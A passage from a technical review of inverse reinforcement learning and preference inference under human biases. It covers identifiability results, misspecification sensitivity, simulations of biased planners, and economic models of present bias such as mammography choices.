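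The two assumptions can't both be true of the same viewer unless all options are equally good. A softmax viewer with a fixed α keeps choosing comedies 27% of the time however much they learn, so their regret grows in proportion to T. These errors show how strong the preference is, because the viewer chooses comedies less often the more they prefer thrillers. A no-regret learner may stop making errors, and then the record no longer shows how strong the preference is.

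Both assumptions also exclude a user caught in the confirmation trap. Such a user never finds out which option is best, so their regret also grows in proportion to T. An observer who mistook them for a no-regret learner would conclude that the last option they chose was the best one. In the simulation by Biechy and colleagues, that conclusion would have been wrong for all 1,824 locked-in users.

### When the observer knows the bias exactly

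An observer who knew the agent's bias exactly should be able to recover its preferences if errors about the bias were the only obstacle. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study an observer in nearly this position. The observer knows how the agent discounts the future, how noisy the agent's choices are, whether the agent is Naive or Sophisticated, and how the agent's actions change the environment. It also sees the agent's complete policy, so only the reward function is unknown.

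Skalse and Abate add a *resolute* type, which sticks to the plan that looked best at the start. With the earlier restaurant numbers, a resolute Alice would take the short route, walk past D2 and eat at the cafe.

For the Naive and Sophisticated types, Skalse and Abate determine exactly which reward functions remain tied. Let Q(s, a) be the value that the agent in state s places on action a, given its discounting and its prediction of its own later choices. The environment must be *episodic*, which means that every possible path ends within a fixed number of steps. Then two reward functions R₁ and R₂ produce the same Naive policy if and only if there is a function Φ that assigns a number to each state, such that

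Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s) for every state s and action a

The same statement holds for the Sophisticated type, with Q calculated from that type's predictions. This is because choice probabilities determine only the differences in value between a state's actions, and these differences stay the same only if every action's value shifts by the same amount. Skalse and Abate also show that every choice of Φ corresponds to some reward function, so the ambiguity is one free number for each state.

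For an agent that discounts exponentially, an ambiguity of this form does little harm in a single environment, because the same policy is best under all the tied reward functions. It can do more harm when the agent discounts hyperbolically, because reward functions that imply the same behaviour from that agent can imply different behaviour if it discounted consistently.

The following numerical example adapts a construction from their proof. An agent with k = 1 chooses between option A, which gives a reward immediately, and option B, which gives one three steps later. The agent makes no other choices before then.

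| | Reward from A | Reward from B | Values to the agent when it chooses | Better option without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | 10 | 20 | A: 10, B: 20/4 = 5 | B, by 10 |
| R₂ | 6 | 4 | A: 6, B: 4/4 = 1 | A, by 2 |

Under both reward functions, the agent values A 5 more than B, so it chooses A with the same probability. A patient agent would have waited for B under R₁ but chosen A under R₂, so the choice of A looks like giving in to temptation only under R₁. Even an observer who knows the agent's bias exactly cannot tell whether the bias led it to the wrong option.

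Skalse and Abate prove two general results of this kind, which cover the resolute type as well. Let d(t) be the weight that the agent gives to a reward t steps away, and take exponential discounting with some factor γ as the standard of consistent choice:

- If d(t) differs from exponential discounting with factor γ at some delay that could occur, there is an environment in which every reward function is tied with another that has a different optimal policy by that standard.
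- If d(1) differs from γ, the same is true in almost every episodic environment. The only requirement is that some action affects the probability of reaching some state other than the end.

For a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1, d(1) is 1/2, so the second result applies to every exponential standard except γ = 1/2. The first result still covers that case, because d(2) is 1/3 while γ² is 1/4.

The restaurant model of Evans and colleagues avoids this ambiguity by restricting the rewards, so an observer can infer which place Alice preferred if she was Naive with a known k. A restaurant gives the same reward however the agent reaches it, and D1 gives the same reward as D2, so the observer can compare choices made at different distances from the same reward.

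The same restriction would resolve the example with options A and B. Suppose the observer also sees the agent choose when B is only one step away. Under R₁ the agent now values both options at 10 and chooses each half the time. Under R₂ it values A at 6 and B at 2, and usually chooses A. This second choice distinguishes the two reward functions only if A and B are worth the same on both occasions. Skalse and Abate allow a different reward for every transition between states, so in their setting the rewards in the second choice could differ from those in the first. Even with only one planner on the bias list, whether the observer can tell R₁ from R₂ depends on the assumption about rewards.

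### Inferring what a decision maker overlooks

A family of biases may also describe what information a person fails to use. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider an emergency room doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. They want to infer the doctor's preference, which is how the doctor weighs the two possible mistakes. The loss is c for treating a patient who is not having a heart attack and 1 − c for failing to treat one who is, where c lies between 0 and 1.

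If a patient is having a heart attack with probability q, the expected loss from treating is c(1 − q) and the expected loss from not treating is (1 − c)q. The first is no larger than the second exactly when q ≥ c. A doctor who uses all the available information therefore treats every patient whose risk is at least c. If this doctor treats everyone with a risk of 15% or more and nobody with a risk below 10%, c must lie between 0.10 and 0.15. By the doctor's own standards, missing a heart attack is then between about 6 and 9 times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily.

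An observer can find c only from decisions made under uncertainty. If the tests were perfect, every patient's risk would be 0 or 1, and every doctor would treat only the patients whose risk is 1, whatever their value of c. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can reliably estimate c from such decisions, however many there are. If the patients' risks are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, their argument shows that 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, provided that c is not too close to 0 or 1. The precision of the estimate depends on how many patients have a risk close to c, because only decisions about those patients narrow the range of possible values for c.

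However, the doctor may not use all the information. Laidlaw and Russell model this by assuming that the doctor considers only certain decision rules, such as those based on blood pressure and heart rate, and picks the best of them. If the observer knows which rules these are, it can calculate each patient's risk from only the information the doctor uses. The doctor's threshold for this risk is again c, and the observer needs about as many decisions as before. The proof requires that raising c never makes the doctor treat a patient they would not have treated at a lower c. Rules based on a fixed set of signs meet this condition.

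Knowing what a doctor overlooks can change the preference an observer infers. In an invented example, one in ten patients with a certain blood pressure and heart rate also has an abnormal ECG (heart trace). Of those with an abnormal ECG, 62% are having a heart attack, compared with 2% of the rest, so the risk for the whole group is 8%. The doctor treats none of these patients. An observer who assumes that the doctor reads the ECGs concludes that c is above 0.62, so the doctor minds an unnecessary treatment more than a missed heart attack. An observer who knows that the doctor ignores the ECGs can conclude only that c is above 0.08.

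The observer often doesn't know which information the doctor uses. Laidlaw and Russell prove that c may still be identifiable if the observer has a family of possibilities, such as every subset of the recorded signs. The doctor's other decisions can show which subset the doctor uses. Suppose the doctor also treats everyone in a second group whose overall risk is 12%, including patients with normal traces, whose risk is only 3%. A doctor who read the traces would not treat patients at 3% and send others home at 62%. If the only open question is whether the doctor reads the traces, the observer can now conclude that the doctor does not and that c is between 0.08 and 0.12.

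This proof needs a further condition, because a different set of signs might happen to imitate the doctor's decisions. For a rival set of signs, let M(c′) be the smallest share of patients on whom any of its optimal rules would disagree with the rule the doctor would use if the cost were c′. Laidlaw and Russell require that, for some constant κ (they call it α),

M(c′) ≤ (1 + κ|c′ − c|) × M(c) for every c′

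This prevents a rival set from matching the doctor closely at the true c while differing sharply at other values. They give a case in which c is not identifiable without such a condition. The observer also needs more data. Halving the error in c takes about four times as many decisions, compared with twice as many when the observer knows what the doctor uses.

Specifying the kind of limitation matters more than limiting its size. Laidlaw and Russell show that c is unidentifiable, even with unlimited data, if the observer makes only the seemingly weaker and safer assumption that the doctor's decisions are nearly optimal, with an expected cost at most slightly above the minimum.

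Their result also depends on the doctor judging risks correctly from whatever information they use. A doctor who doubles every small probability and has c = 0.2 treats patients whose true risk is 10% or more, because that feels like 20%. An accurate doctor with c = 0.1 makes the same decisions about these patients. Laidlaw and Russell leave such distortions to later work, along with the problem that an observer rarely knows the true risks.

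### What the four results have in common

| | Assumed about the agent | Unknown to the observer | Data | What the data identify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biechy and colleagues | Thompson sampling, with either no bias or one specified bias | Whether the agent is biased, and how good the options are | Choices, with or without forced failures | Static bias: nothing from choices alone. Strong confirmation bias: whether it is present, after enough forced failures |
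| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | A no-regret learner, or a softmax learner with known noise whose estimates converge | The rewards | Choices made while learning | No-regret: the best option only. Softmax: the rewards, once their sum is fixed |
| Skalse and Abate | Known type, noise and discounting | The rewards | The whole policy in one known environment | For Naive and Sophisticated agents, the rewards up to one free number per state |
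| Laidlaw and Russell | The best rule within one of several known classes | The cost of each mistake and, in the hardest case, the class | Uncertain decisions with known risks | The relative cost of the two mistakes, if the classes meet the stated conditions |

Each positive result establishes what an observer can learn from the data about an agent in its family, but not that a given person belongs to that family. The data can sometimes rule out membership. For example, if a doctor's decisions fit no set of signs at any value of c, the observer knows that the family is wrong. But a good fit doesn't show that the family is right, because an agent outside it, such as the doctor who doubles small probabilities, can behave in exactly the same way.

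The proofs also do not show how wrong an observer would be about an agent outside the family. For example, Skalse and Abate leave open what happens when the observer assumes one discount function and the agent uses another.

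## Simulation experiments with missing and learned biases

To measure how wrong an observer is about an agent outside its model, researchers need to know what the agent wants, and with people they don't. Chan and colleagues point out that even asking volunteers to state their reward functions would not help, because the experimenter would first have to know which irrationalities affect such statements. In a simulation, researchers choose both the reward function and the bias, so they can leave the bias off the observer's list and measure the resulting error.

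### Predicting well with the wrong values

In a 2017 post, Steinhardt and Evans give an example of how a wrong model can go unnoticed. Someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks the person simply enjoys boring tasks predicts their actions correctly on 99 of the 100 days. An observer who understands the plan could get every day right, but might make two wrong predictions after slightly misunderstanding its details. The second observer would then be 98% accurate, and anyone choosing between the two models by accuracy would pick the false one.

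Steinhardt and Evans doubt that we can count on a model to predict the details of boring tasks better because it knows a person's goal. They find the argument for this reasonable, which is that people who work towards a goal do such tasks in a particular way. But language models that treated text as a plain sequence of words predicted the next word better than models built on trees, even though sentences have a tree structure according to linguistic theory.

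Wrong assumptions about what people know or can remember cause similar errors. The restaurant model of Evans and colleagues allows for agents who don't know that a restaurant has closed, but not for agents who forget. An observer who assumes that people never forget might see someone repeatedly reset their passwords and infer that they like resetting them.

A new situation exposes some of these errors. If a shortcut to the goal appears on day 50, the person will take it, but the first observer expects them to continue the boring work. Other errors can stay hidden even in new situations. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed, perhaps because he denies the harm or expects to relapse whatever he does. The theory that Bob values smoking accurately predicts his behaviour in many imagined situations, but they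 think it may still be false. They think people reject it because of their experience with addiction, which is hard to state as a formal assumption.

### Leaving the bias off the list

Chan and colleagues measured what a missing bias costs. They started from the Bellman update, a calculation that a rational planner repeats until its values stop changing:

V(s) ← max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], summed over all next states s′

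V(s) is the value of being in state s, and γ is the discount factor. Each part of the formula offers a way to go wrong, and changing the parts one at a time gave them eight kinds of irrational planner:

| Part of the update | Bias | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Noisy rationality | The planner averages over actions and favours the better ones |
| Transition probabilities | Illusion of control | Likely outcomes seem even likelier |
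| Transition probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | Good or bad outcomes seem likelier than they are |
| Reward | Prospect bias | Large gains and losses shrink, and losses can count for more than gains |
| Adding present and future reward | Extremal | Only the best moment counts, not the total |
| Discounting | Three kinds of short-sightedness | A lower γ, a horizon of a few steps, or hyperbolic discounting |

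Each bias has a single number that sets its strength. For the illusion of control, the planner raises every transition probability to the power n and rescales the results to sum to one. With n = 2, an action that has an 80% chance of working and only one way to fail seems to the planner to have a 94% chance of working.

The first environments were 20 random ones with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. The second was a five-by-five grid with holes to avoid and two rewards to choose between. The third was a driving simulation in which a car merges into traffic. The observer's score was its *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it finally gives to the true reward function. An observer who learns nothing keeps the log loss of the prior, and one who becomes confident of a wrong reward function does worse.

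In the smoker example, an observer who starts with even odds between mild and severe harm has a log loss of 0.69. Suppose the harm is severe and the smoker is present-biased, but the observer assumes the smoker is a patient planner. After seeing the smoker have just one cigarette, the observer gives severe harm a probability of about 1 in 300, and the log loss rises to 5.7.

The same thing happened in Chan and colleagues' simulations when the observer wrongly assumed noisy rationality. They plot the loss without stating a figure, but report that it was much larger than the differences between one correctly modelled bias and another. In one grid example, a short-sighted agent sees only a nearby reward and goes to it. The observer assumes the agent also considered the larger reward further away, and infers that the nearby one is worth nearly as much.

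However, the list did not always have to include the real planner to be useful. In many cases, an observer who knew the kind of bias but had its strength wrong still did much better than one who assumed noisy rationality. The same was true of an observer who confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a short horizon.

A biased agent could reveal more about its reward than a rational one, if the observer knew the bias. The driving simulation had four possible reward functions, so guessing among them gives a log loss of 1.39. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, the observer's log loss was 1.383, so it learned almost nothing. When the driver planned three steps ahead, the log loss was 0.690, about as good as reducing the four possibilities to two. The far-sighted driver merged in much the same way under every reward function. The short-sighted one left the road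 to overtake if its reward function gave enough weight to speed, and merged otherwise.

In the random environments, every bias except prospect bias was, at some strength, more informative than rationality. But Chan and colleagues gave the observer the correct planner in these comparisons. An observer without it may interpret the driver's swerve off the road differently.

### How much a small error can matter

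No list will contain a person's exact planner, so it matters whether a nearly correct planner leads to a nearly correct reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved a discouraging result and an encouraging one about this.

The discouraging result is that in environments with continuous actions, such as how far to turn a wheel, a tiny error in the assumed planner can make the inferred reward badly wrong. For any assumed planner and any set of observed actions, there is a true planner arbitrarily close to the assumed one for which the observed actions are the most likely ones, but the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest error possible.

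In one example, an agent picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ, also between 0 and 1, determines whether it prefers high or low numbers. The observer sees the choice 0.9, assumes a softmax planner and infers a θ near 1. The true planner is identical to softmax unless θ is below 0.001, in which case it multiplies the probability density in a tiny interval around 0.9 by a billion. If the interval is 10^−15 wide, this moves only about a millionth of the total probability, so the two planners are almost the same. But under the true planner, a θ below 0.001 explains the choice far better than any higher value.

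Hong and colleagues think that such cases are unlikely in practice, because someone has to build the bias around the very actions that the observer happens to see. Their encouraging result excludes them by requiring both planners to be *strongly log-concave* in the reward parameters. Roughly, an action that becomes less likely as a reward grows must not become more likely again as the reward grows further. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Then

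E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) × D

Here θ* is the true reward parameter, θ̃ is the inferred one, and c measures how strongly log-concave the planners are. D is the difference between what the person does and what the assumed planner would do with the true reward, averaged over the states the person visits. The expected error shrinks to zero as D does.

They also bounded D for particular biases, but these bounds can be very loose. If a person has five actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.8, and the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.9, the bound on D is 50. A bound that large allows almost any disagreement between the two planners.

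Hong and colleagues' experiments were more reassuring than this number. In three grid worlds, the agent could head for a distant goal of unknown value or stop at a nearer square worth 1, and it slipped in an unintended direction 30% of the time. Hong and colleagues made the agent underestimate the slipping or discount the future too heavily. As they increased either bias, the error in the inferred value grew gradually. They found the same in Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft, with the position of the landing pad as the unknown reward.

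They then recorded ten people playing the game. The players did not allow properly for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them and gave the observer a series of models, ranging from near-optimal play to that imitation. The observer located the pad more accurately as the model came closer to the imitation.

This is good evidence that better models of people help, but only if "better" means a smaller D. Because D compares the two planners *at the true reward*, an observer who does not know the reward cannot calculate D. Predictive accuracy is no substitute, as the first observer in the 99-day example shows. If its planner cannot look 100 days ahead, it can still predict 99 days by wrongly inferring that the person loves boring work. Given the person's true reward, the same planner would predict that they never start,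 so D is large even though the fit is almost perfect.

The game also allowed few other explanations, because the observer had to infer only one number, the position of the pad, and already knew that the player wanted to land on it. Hong and colleagues assume throughout that a unique reward fits best, because they regard identifiability as a separate question.

### What a wrong planner can get right

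Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors in the planner are harmless. The observer assumes a planner f, the person really uses g, and with unlimited data the observer settles on some reward R_h that satisfies

f(R_h) = g(R*)

where R* is the true reward. The assumed planner is *robust* to g if every such R_h agrees with R* about what is best. Skalse and Abate consider two standards of agreement. Under the weaker one, the two reward functions have the same optimal policies. Under the stronger one, they rank all policies in the same order, which would matter to a helper that can't carry out the best policy and has to choose among the others.

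By the weaker standard, the softmax model is robust to g if and only if g gives every action some probability and the most probable actions in each state are exactly the optimal ones. Under this theorem, a person can make many mistakes, of any size and in any pattern, and these still count as random error rather than bias if their most frequent choice in every state is the right one. The smoker who would be better off abstaining but smokes 73% of the time counts as biased, because their most frequent choice is the wrong one.

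A wrong value of α is the only error the softmax model tolerates under the stronger standard. A model that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no error, even under the weaker standard.

Nearly every model also fails if the observer has the discount factor wrong. Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.9 is indifferent between a reward of 10 now and another reward three steps later. The later reward must be worth about 13.7 to them before discounting, because 13.7 × 0.9³ ≈ 10. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.5 infers 80. Skalse and Abate find this sensitivity surprising because researchers usually choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. The same failure occurs if the observer is wrong about how actions change the environment, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends this result to a wide class of models.

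Restricting the possible rewards usually makes little difference to these theorems, but it can remove the counterexamples behind the negative ones. In Skalse and Abate's example, only one transition has any reward. The discount factor then no longer affects which policy is best, so an observer's error about the planner's discount factor does no harm.

These theorems require the inferred reward to have exactly the same optimal policies as the true one, and Skalse and Abate expected a slightly wrong discount factor to lead to similar policies. In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measured the size of the error and concluded that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

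Skalse and Abate disagree with Hong and colleagues partly about what counts as a large error. Hong and colleagues measure error as the squared distance between reward parameters. If the cafe is worth 0.01 to Alice and the donut 0, and the observer infers the reverse, the squared distance is only 0.0002, even though the observer has her preference backwards. Skalse and Abate remove the differences that do not affect how a reward function ranks policies, and then rescale every reward function to the same length. On their scale, two reward functions that rank all policies alike are at distance 0, and a reward function and its negative are at distance 1, the maximum.

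Skalse and Abate want a guarantee for every reward function that the model allows, whereas Hong and colleagues bound the average error for planners that respond smoothly to rewards and test a few natural biases. A designer with good reason to believe that people resemble those planners can be somewhat reassured by Hong and colleagues' results, but observed behaviour alone cannot justify that belief.

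### Learning the planner from data

A designer who doesn't trust any list of biases could try to learn the planner instead. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* reports an early attempt from 2019. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. If the only bias on the list is hyperbolic discounting, the observer may infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. A machine trying to help might then delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

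Shah and colleagues built six kinds of simulated agent: optimal, Naive, Sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident. An overconfident agent overestimates the probability of the most likely result of each move, so it walks close to danger. They also made a noisy version of each, for a total of twelve agents. The agents moved through random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a positive or negative reward.

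To represent an unknown planner, the researchers used a *value iteration network*, a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. Its layers imitate the Bellman update. Each layer computes the value of a square from the values of the squares around it, but the network learns from data how to combine them. Because every step is differentiable, the researchers could calculate how a small change to any part would affect the match with the agent's behaviour. They could therefore hold the rewards fixed and adjust the planner, do the reverse, or adjust both together.

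Both algorithms assume that the agent plans the same way in similar environments. This assumption stops the observer from fitting a different planner to every grid, but it does not exclude the negated planner, so each algorithm needs a second assumption that does.

- Algorithm 1 assumes that the observer knows the rewards in some tasks. It learns the planner from 7,000 of these tasks and then uses it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. In the known tasks the negated planner would walk away from the rewards that the agent walks towards, so it fits badly.
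- Algorithm 2 assumes that the agent is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate 7,000 simulated optimal agents, and then adjusts the planner and the rewards together on 8,000 demonstrations. The negated planner is about as far as possible from this starting point.

Near-optimality and known rewards are both normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Assuming near-optimality means assuming something about how well people pursue what they want. Somebody also has to supply the known rewards, and if that person labels every reward with the wrong sign, Algorithm 1 will learn the negated planner even from good demonstrations.

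Shah and colleagues compared the two algorithms with the same network trained to imitate either optimal or noisily rational agents, and with an exact planner that assumes no bias and no noise. They scored each method by how much true reward someone would collect by planning perfectly for the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. These are averages calculated from their results:

| Method | Six agents without noise | Six noisy agents | All twelve |
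|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimality | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Algorithm 1 (some rewards known) | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Algorithm 2 (near-optimal start) | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact planner, no bias or noise | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

Over all twelve agents, learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions. But Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's approximation errors outweighed the benefit of learning the planner. For the optimal agent, the exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward, against 86.9% for Algorithm 1 and 86.2% for Algorithm 2 (88.5% in their full results).

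The averages support that conclusion for agents without noise. The exact planner ignored the bias and still beat both learning algorithms by about nine points. This is partly because an observer can score well by knowing which square is best, without understanding the agent's detours, and a Naive agent that eventually reaches that square reveals it. For noisy agents the result reversed, and the exact planner recovered only about half of the reward. The network that assumed optimality did equally badly on these agents, so the problem seems to be the assumption that agents never err at random. An exact planner that allows for noise would have been a fairer comparison, but Shah and colleagues don't report one.

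They also removed the near-optimal start from Algorithm 2, so that the network learned the planner and rewards together from scratch. The share of reward it recovered fell to 2.6%. When they alternated between adjusting the planner and the rewards, the share was −3.9%, slightly worse than standing still on an empty square.

Yet the network that recovered 2.6% of the reward predicted the agents' actions best. When the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal agent's actions. Algorithm 2 with its near-optimal start predicted 63.6%, and the exact planner, which had recovered almost all of the reward, predicted 25.7%. Accuracy is a rough measure here, since several actions are often equally good, but the ranking by prediction is almost the reverse of the ranking by reward. A model of any size that predicts human choices very well may likewise recover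 little of people's preferences.

### Inferring what a driver overlooks

Shah and colleagues expected better planners to make their method more practical, and planners have improved since 2019. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) estimated biases in simulated traffic scenes taken from real roads. They treated the reward as known, which avoided the ambiguity between planner and reward.

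Their driver can't attend to everything. At the start of a trip it selects a set C of objects to notice, and then plans perfectly for a world that contains only those objects. The probability of selecting a set is

P(C | s) ∝ exp(V(s, π_C) − |C| + H(s, C))

V(s, π_C) is how well the resulting plan works in the real world, |C| is the number of objects noticed, and H is the bias. For example, H might subtract 10 for each patch of ice in the set, so the driver tends to overlook ice. The observer knows the rewards and looks for the biases that make the driver's route most probable.

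The first test used a small grid with ice, traffic cones and parked cars. The reward for reaching the goal was 100, the penalty for hitting a cone was 10, and the penalty for hitting a parked car was 100, which also ended the trip. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with random biases and recorded 125 trips by each. They recovered the biases about ice and cones well, but the bias about parked cars less well. Overlooking a car in its path can reduce a driver's total reward by 200, the penalty plus the lost reward for reaching the goal, and the biases ranged only from −50 to 50. A driver with almost any bias in that range will notice the car, so little can be inferred from its route about which bias it has.

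Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether a standard method could explain the same behaviour by rewards alone. They simulated a driver who tends to overlook ice, and let an observer who assumed full attention add a bonus for driving on ice. The best-fitting driver behaved too noisily, sometimes missed the goal, and visited mainly one of two ice patches that the simulated driver visited about equally. They conclude that inferring rewards is not always enough to capture a driver with limited attention. That conclusion depends on how few rewards they allowed. A separate reward for every action in every square could match how often the driver takes each action there, and the observer would then conclude that the driver likes ice in some places and not in others.

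The larger test used ten scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. In these scenes, cars had to yield, merge or change lanes. A pre-trained driving program controlled one car, and the others followed their recorded paths. The program processed only one other vehicle at a time, and three biases concerning each vehicle's direction and likely path influenced which one it processed. The method reliably recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers from 80 trips (about 12 minutes of driving) per driver.

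All of these drivers were simulated, and the researchers specified the three possible biases in advance. They leave human data, learned biases and the joint inference of rewards and biases to later work. Their experiment is close to the first half of Algorithm 1, which infers the planner from known rewards. Assuming the rewards are known is reasonable for driving, since nearly everyone wants to arrive without a crash. It would be harder to justify for Alice, whose reward is what we are trying to infer.

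### Letting a program propose the list

*AutoToM* (2025) describes a program that builds a model of an agent for each question. One component runs inverse planning with the current model. The other uses the question and the result to propose changes to the model, such as which moments in the story to consider. The program repeats these steps until the model gives a confident answer. No designer fixes the possible beliefs or goals in advance, and the paper notes that either set could be infinite.

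This makes the list much more flexible, but at any moment the program still compares only the explanations it has proposed. Searching for confident answers could also favour lists that are too short. For instance, a program that selected lists only by confidence would leave out the habit planner, because adding it made the observer of Alice's walk much less sure of her preference.

The program's inverse planning cannot rule out negated planners either. If the program never generates the explanation that Alice works skilfully towards what she hates, that is because of how it generates explanations. It may well generate the ones a sensible person would, and then its answers will often be right. In that case the normative assumption is in the component that generates explanations, where it is harder to inspect than the three agent types that Evans and colleagues wrote down.

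## Field data: present bias in economic choices

Unlike the designer of a simulation, economists who study real choices do not know people's true preferences. Some have tried to separate these preferences from a single bias, the tendency to give extra weight to the present. Even with only one bias to consider, they need information beyond the choices themselves to separate the two.

### How economists model a sequence of choices

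Their main tool is *dynamic discrete choice*, a family of models in which someone repeatedly picks one of a few options and each choice affects the situations they face later. In a well-known early example, John Rust modelled decisions about when to replace bus engines. The economist observes the state s, but not everything that affects the person's choice at the time. As *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains, the model therefore adds an unobserved term ε(a) to the value Q(s, a) of each option, and the person always picks the option with the highest total. If the unobserved terms follow an extreme value distribution, the choices look to the economist as if they came from the softmax rule.

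Noisy rationality and dynamic discrete choice share a formula but differ in its interpretation. Under noisy rationality, someone who passes up the option with higher expected utility has made an error, whereas under dynamic discrete choice they had a good reason that the economist could not see. The two interpretations predict the same choice probabilities, so economists who choose one make a normative assumption before they consider any bias.

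Economists want the utility function because it lets them evaluate policies that nobody has tried. Denmark, for instance, has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied little, so there is little data on what a lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danish car owners want and then simulated other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel could make most citizens better off, raise total tax revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. The claim that most citizens would be better off depends on having the right utility function.

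Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002) proved that choices alone do not determine both the utility function and the discount factor. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) extends the result to people with present bias. If the utility of one option is fixed at zero, then for any assumed amount of discounting and present bias, exactly one utility function for the other options reproduces the observed choices.

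The proof works backwards from the last period. Nothing comes after that period, so the economist can calculate its utilities directly from the choice frequencies, and these give the value of reaching that period in each state. One period earlier, the economist takes the log odds of each choice and subtracts the discounted value of what follows, which leaves the utility for that period. The economist repeats this back to the first period, and the utility calculated at each step compensates for whatever discounting the economist assumed.

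*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an extreme case, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This reward fits the behaviour perfectly and makes every future state worth zero, so the person seems to want each step for its own sake, as under Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy planner.

Fixing one option's utility at zero also removes the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate found for agents whose bias is known, one free number per state. But this is an assumption that the choices cannot disprove. If some people actually find staying at home unpleasant, a model that sets its utility to zero can still match every choice while getting the utilities and forecasts wrong.

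### Dislike or present bias

Economists usually describe present bias with *beta-delta discounting*, also called quasi-hyperbolic discounting. A person values a stream of utilities u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on at

u₀ + β × (δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here δ is an ordinary discount factor and β, which lies between 0 and 1, measures present bias. When β = 1, the person discounts exponentially. The hyperbolic curve in the restaurant model falls steeply at first and then more gently, whereas β applies all of the extra discounting between now and the next period.

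Beta-delta discounting can produce the same reversal as in the earlier choice between $70 and $80, because β applies to both sums when both are in the future, but only to the $80 once the $70 is available.

A third parameter, β̃, is the present bias people expect to have later. Sophisticated people have β̃ = β, naive people have β̃ = 1, and partially naive people have a β̃ between the two.

In an example with invented numbers, a woman decides each year whether to have a mammogram, an X-ray that screens for breast cancer. The examination has a utility of u today and a health benefit of B later, and δ is 1. The log odds that she goes are u + βB. She goes 27% of the time, so the log odds are about −1. If B is 4, she may strongly dislike the examination (u = −5) and give the future full weight (β = 1), since −5 + 4 = −1. Or she may dislike it less (u = −3) and give the future half weight (β =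 0.5), since −3 + 0.5 × 4 = −1. Every other value of β also fits with some degree of dislike.

If she strongly dislikes the examination, her dislike outweighs the benefit, and she is right to stay at home on most days. If she is present-biased, the examination is worth −3 + 4 = 1 to her by the standard of her long-run plans, and she would go 73% of the time if she followed those plans.

Some forecasts are the same under both explanations. If the clinic pays her an amount worth 1 on the day, the log odds of her going rise to 0 in either case, and she goes half the time. Other researchers have proved that the answers to certain "what if" questions do not depend on which of the utility functions that fit the data equally well is true. A health service may be able to ignore the problem if it only wants to know how many women a payment will bring in, but not if it wants to know whether those women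 are better off for having come.

### Variables that change only the future

To separate the two explanations, economists look for an *exclusion restriction*. This is a variable that changes someone's future prospects but has no effect on the utility they get today. Suppose a second group of women has a higher risk of cancer, so that the benefit of screening is 8 instead of 4, and finds the examination exactly as unpleasant as the first group does. With strong dislike and no present bias, the log odds in this group are −5 + 8 = 3, and 95% go. With present bias they are −3 + 0.5 × 8 = 1, and 73% go. More generally,

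β = (difference in log odds) / (difference in B)

If 27% of one group and 73% of the other have a mammogram, β is 2/4, or 0.5. The economist must know B for each group to calculate this. In a full model, B comes from data on how people's states change over time and from the utilities and discounting that the economist is trying to estimate.

Fang and Wang (2015), in *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, applied this idea to adult women's real decisions about mammography. They wanted to find out how important present bias and naivety were in those decisions, so their model had all three parameters, β, β̃ and δ. They divided what the economist observes about a woman into two parts, x_r and x_e, and required that

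u_i(x_r, x_e) = u_i(x_r, x_e′) for every option i

Two women who differ only in x_e therefore get the same immediate utility from the same choice, although their prospects may differ.

Fang and Wang also claimed to prove that such restrictions are enough. The choice data supply as many equations as there are unknown utilities, so the three discounting parameters are extra unknowns. Each exclusion restriction adds an equation, so four or more give the model more equations than unknowns. The proof used a theorem that, under a technical condition, such a system has no solution for almost all possible data. The true parameters must be a solution for data that the model itself generated, so Fang and Wang concluded that these parameters were the only solution.

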